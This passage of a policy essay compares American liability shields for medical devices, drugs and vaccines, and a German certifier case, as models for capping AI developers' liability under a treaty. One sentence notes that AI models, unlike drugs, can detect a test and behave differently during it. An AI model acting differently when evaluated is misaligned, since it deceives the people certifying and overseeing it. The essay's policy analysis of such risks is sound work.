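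The FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis heart lead as a change to an existing device, without new trials in patients, much as the 737 MAX was certified as a new version of an older aircraft. Medtronic stopped selling the lead in 2007 because the wires were breaking, after surgeons had implanted about 268,000. Courts dismissed many of the lawsuits under Riegel v. Medtronic, which bars most state-law claims over devices with FDA premarket approval, although the company later settled for $268 million.

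The Supreme Court reached the opposite result for brand-name drugs in Wyeth v. Levine (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost an arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky manner. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the maker could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission, so the Court let Levine keep an award of about $6.7 million. It reasoned that lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards" and that the FDA cannot monitor 11,000 drugs alone. In 2011, the Court barred such claims against makers of generic copies, which must use the brand's label. In 2019, it explained that a brand-name maker can still defend itself by proving that it gave the FDA all the relevant information and that the agency refused the warning.

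Michigan protected the makers of approved drugs more than any other state did. Under a 1995 law, an FDA-approved drug was not legally defective if its label complied with the approval, unless the maker had bribed an official or withheld information that would have changed the decision. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that patients could use this exception only if the FDA itself had found that the maker had deceived it, which the agency rarely does. When Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to people who had taken its painkiller Vioxx, Michigan patients who had suffered heart attacks after taking it had almost no legal claim to bargain with. The state repealed the law in December 2023, effective February 2024.

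In 1986, Congress limited vaccine makers' liability and created a fund to compensate injured people. By the mid-1980s, parents had been filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the whooping cough vaccine, and two of its three American makers had left the market. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents now finances the fund. Injured people claim from the fund first. They do not have to prove fault, or causation if the injury is listed and appears within a set time. They can then reject the award and sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot claim that the vaccine's design was defective. Courts also presume that a maker's warnings were adequate if they met the FDA's requirements, unless the maker withheld information.

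The fund had paid more than $5 billion by 2025, though government auditors found in 2014 that most claims had taken years. A separate American scheme for emergency products, which covered COVID vaccines, did far worse. By June 2024 it had received more than 13,000 COVID claims and found fewer than 100 eligible, while the manufacturers kept their immunity. In Germany, by contrast, a court has held the state liable, according to Euronews' *German court says federal government liable for COVID vaccine injury claims* (2026).

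### What the studies measured

Most studies of the effects of American liability shields support them, at least in the settings they examined. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009) found evidence that the vaccine law increased economic efficiency without making vaccines less safe. Finkelstein (2004) found that clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold after three policies made vaccines for the relevant diseases more profitable, but only one of those policies was the liability law. The other two increased demand.

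Liability shields can also make users more careful. A 1994 law ended most of manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found that an aircraft's chance of an accident fell after it reached that age, apparently because owners and pilots took fewer risks when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. The banks in the payments case could similarly start checking large transfers themselves. A hospital can secure its own computers, but it cannot control the model that its attackers use.

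The evidence on how liability affects innovation is mixed. Galasso and Luo found that when lawsuits frightened the suppliers of materials for medical implants in the early 1990s, inventors patented far fewer implants. They also found that laws limiting doctors' liability reduced patents for medical devices, presumably because doctors had less need of safer tools. A cap on AI developers' liability might similarly shrink the market for AI monitoring tools.

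Michigan's law provides little evidence about safety. The state has about 3 per cent of the American population, so a company selling nationwide had almost no reason to change a drug or its label because of the law. None of these studies concerns a product that can detect a test and behave differently during it.

### What separates the better shields from the worse

The American rules differ most in what happens to the victim and in what the maker risks by staying silent.

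| Rule | Who pays when the shield blocks a claim | What happens if the maker withheld information |
|---|---|---|
| Approved high-risk devices | Nobody, unless the maker settles | The FDA can punish the maker, but patients gain little |
| Brand-name drug warnings | The maker, since the shield seldom applies | The maker cannot use the shield |
| Michigan drug law, 1996–2024 | Nobody | Protection ended only if the FDA found deception |
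| Childhood vaccines | The fund | The maker loses the presumption about its warnings |

Compensation matters most. The vaccine law compensated people for the claims it took away, while Michigan gave its patients nothing. An AI fund would be harder to run, because doctors know roughly which injuries a vaccine can cause and nobody has a similar list of harms for frontier models. It would also need far more money, since the payments case alone would cost $6 billion, more than the vaccine fund paid in its first 35 years.

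A liability shield should also depend on what the developer does after certification. Makers of drugs, devices and vaccines must report serious harm to the regulator, but the brand-name drug rule also requires a maker to warn people sooner if it can do so without waiting for the regulator. The developer of a closed AI model is in a similar position because it can change its safeguards in a day. It should lose protection for later accidents if it learns of a danger and does nothing, as the model clause already partly provides. That rule would have exposed Boeing to liability for accidents after the first crash, whatever the FAA decided.

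The Michigan case shows that if a treaty withdraws protection from developers that withheld information, a court must be able to decide for itself whether a developer did so. If victims had to wait for the certifier to declare that it had been misled, they would depend on an organisation with strong reasons not to admit it.

The certifier should be liable too, but for less than TÜV faced. The French test is fair because it holds auditors liable only for ignoring a sign that a careful auditor would have followed up, not for failing to uncover every fraud. A treaty could apply that test in every member country and cap the certifier's share at an amount it must insure. If the developer has gone bankrupt, a compensation fund would have to cover the rest, since a €35.8 million payment from a careless inspector covers only about 7% of €500 million in damage.
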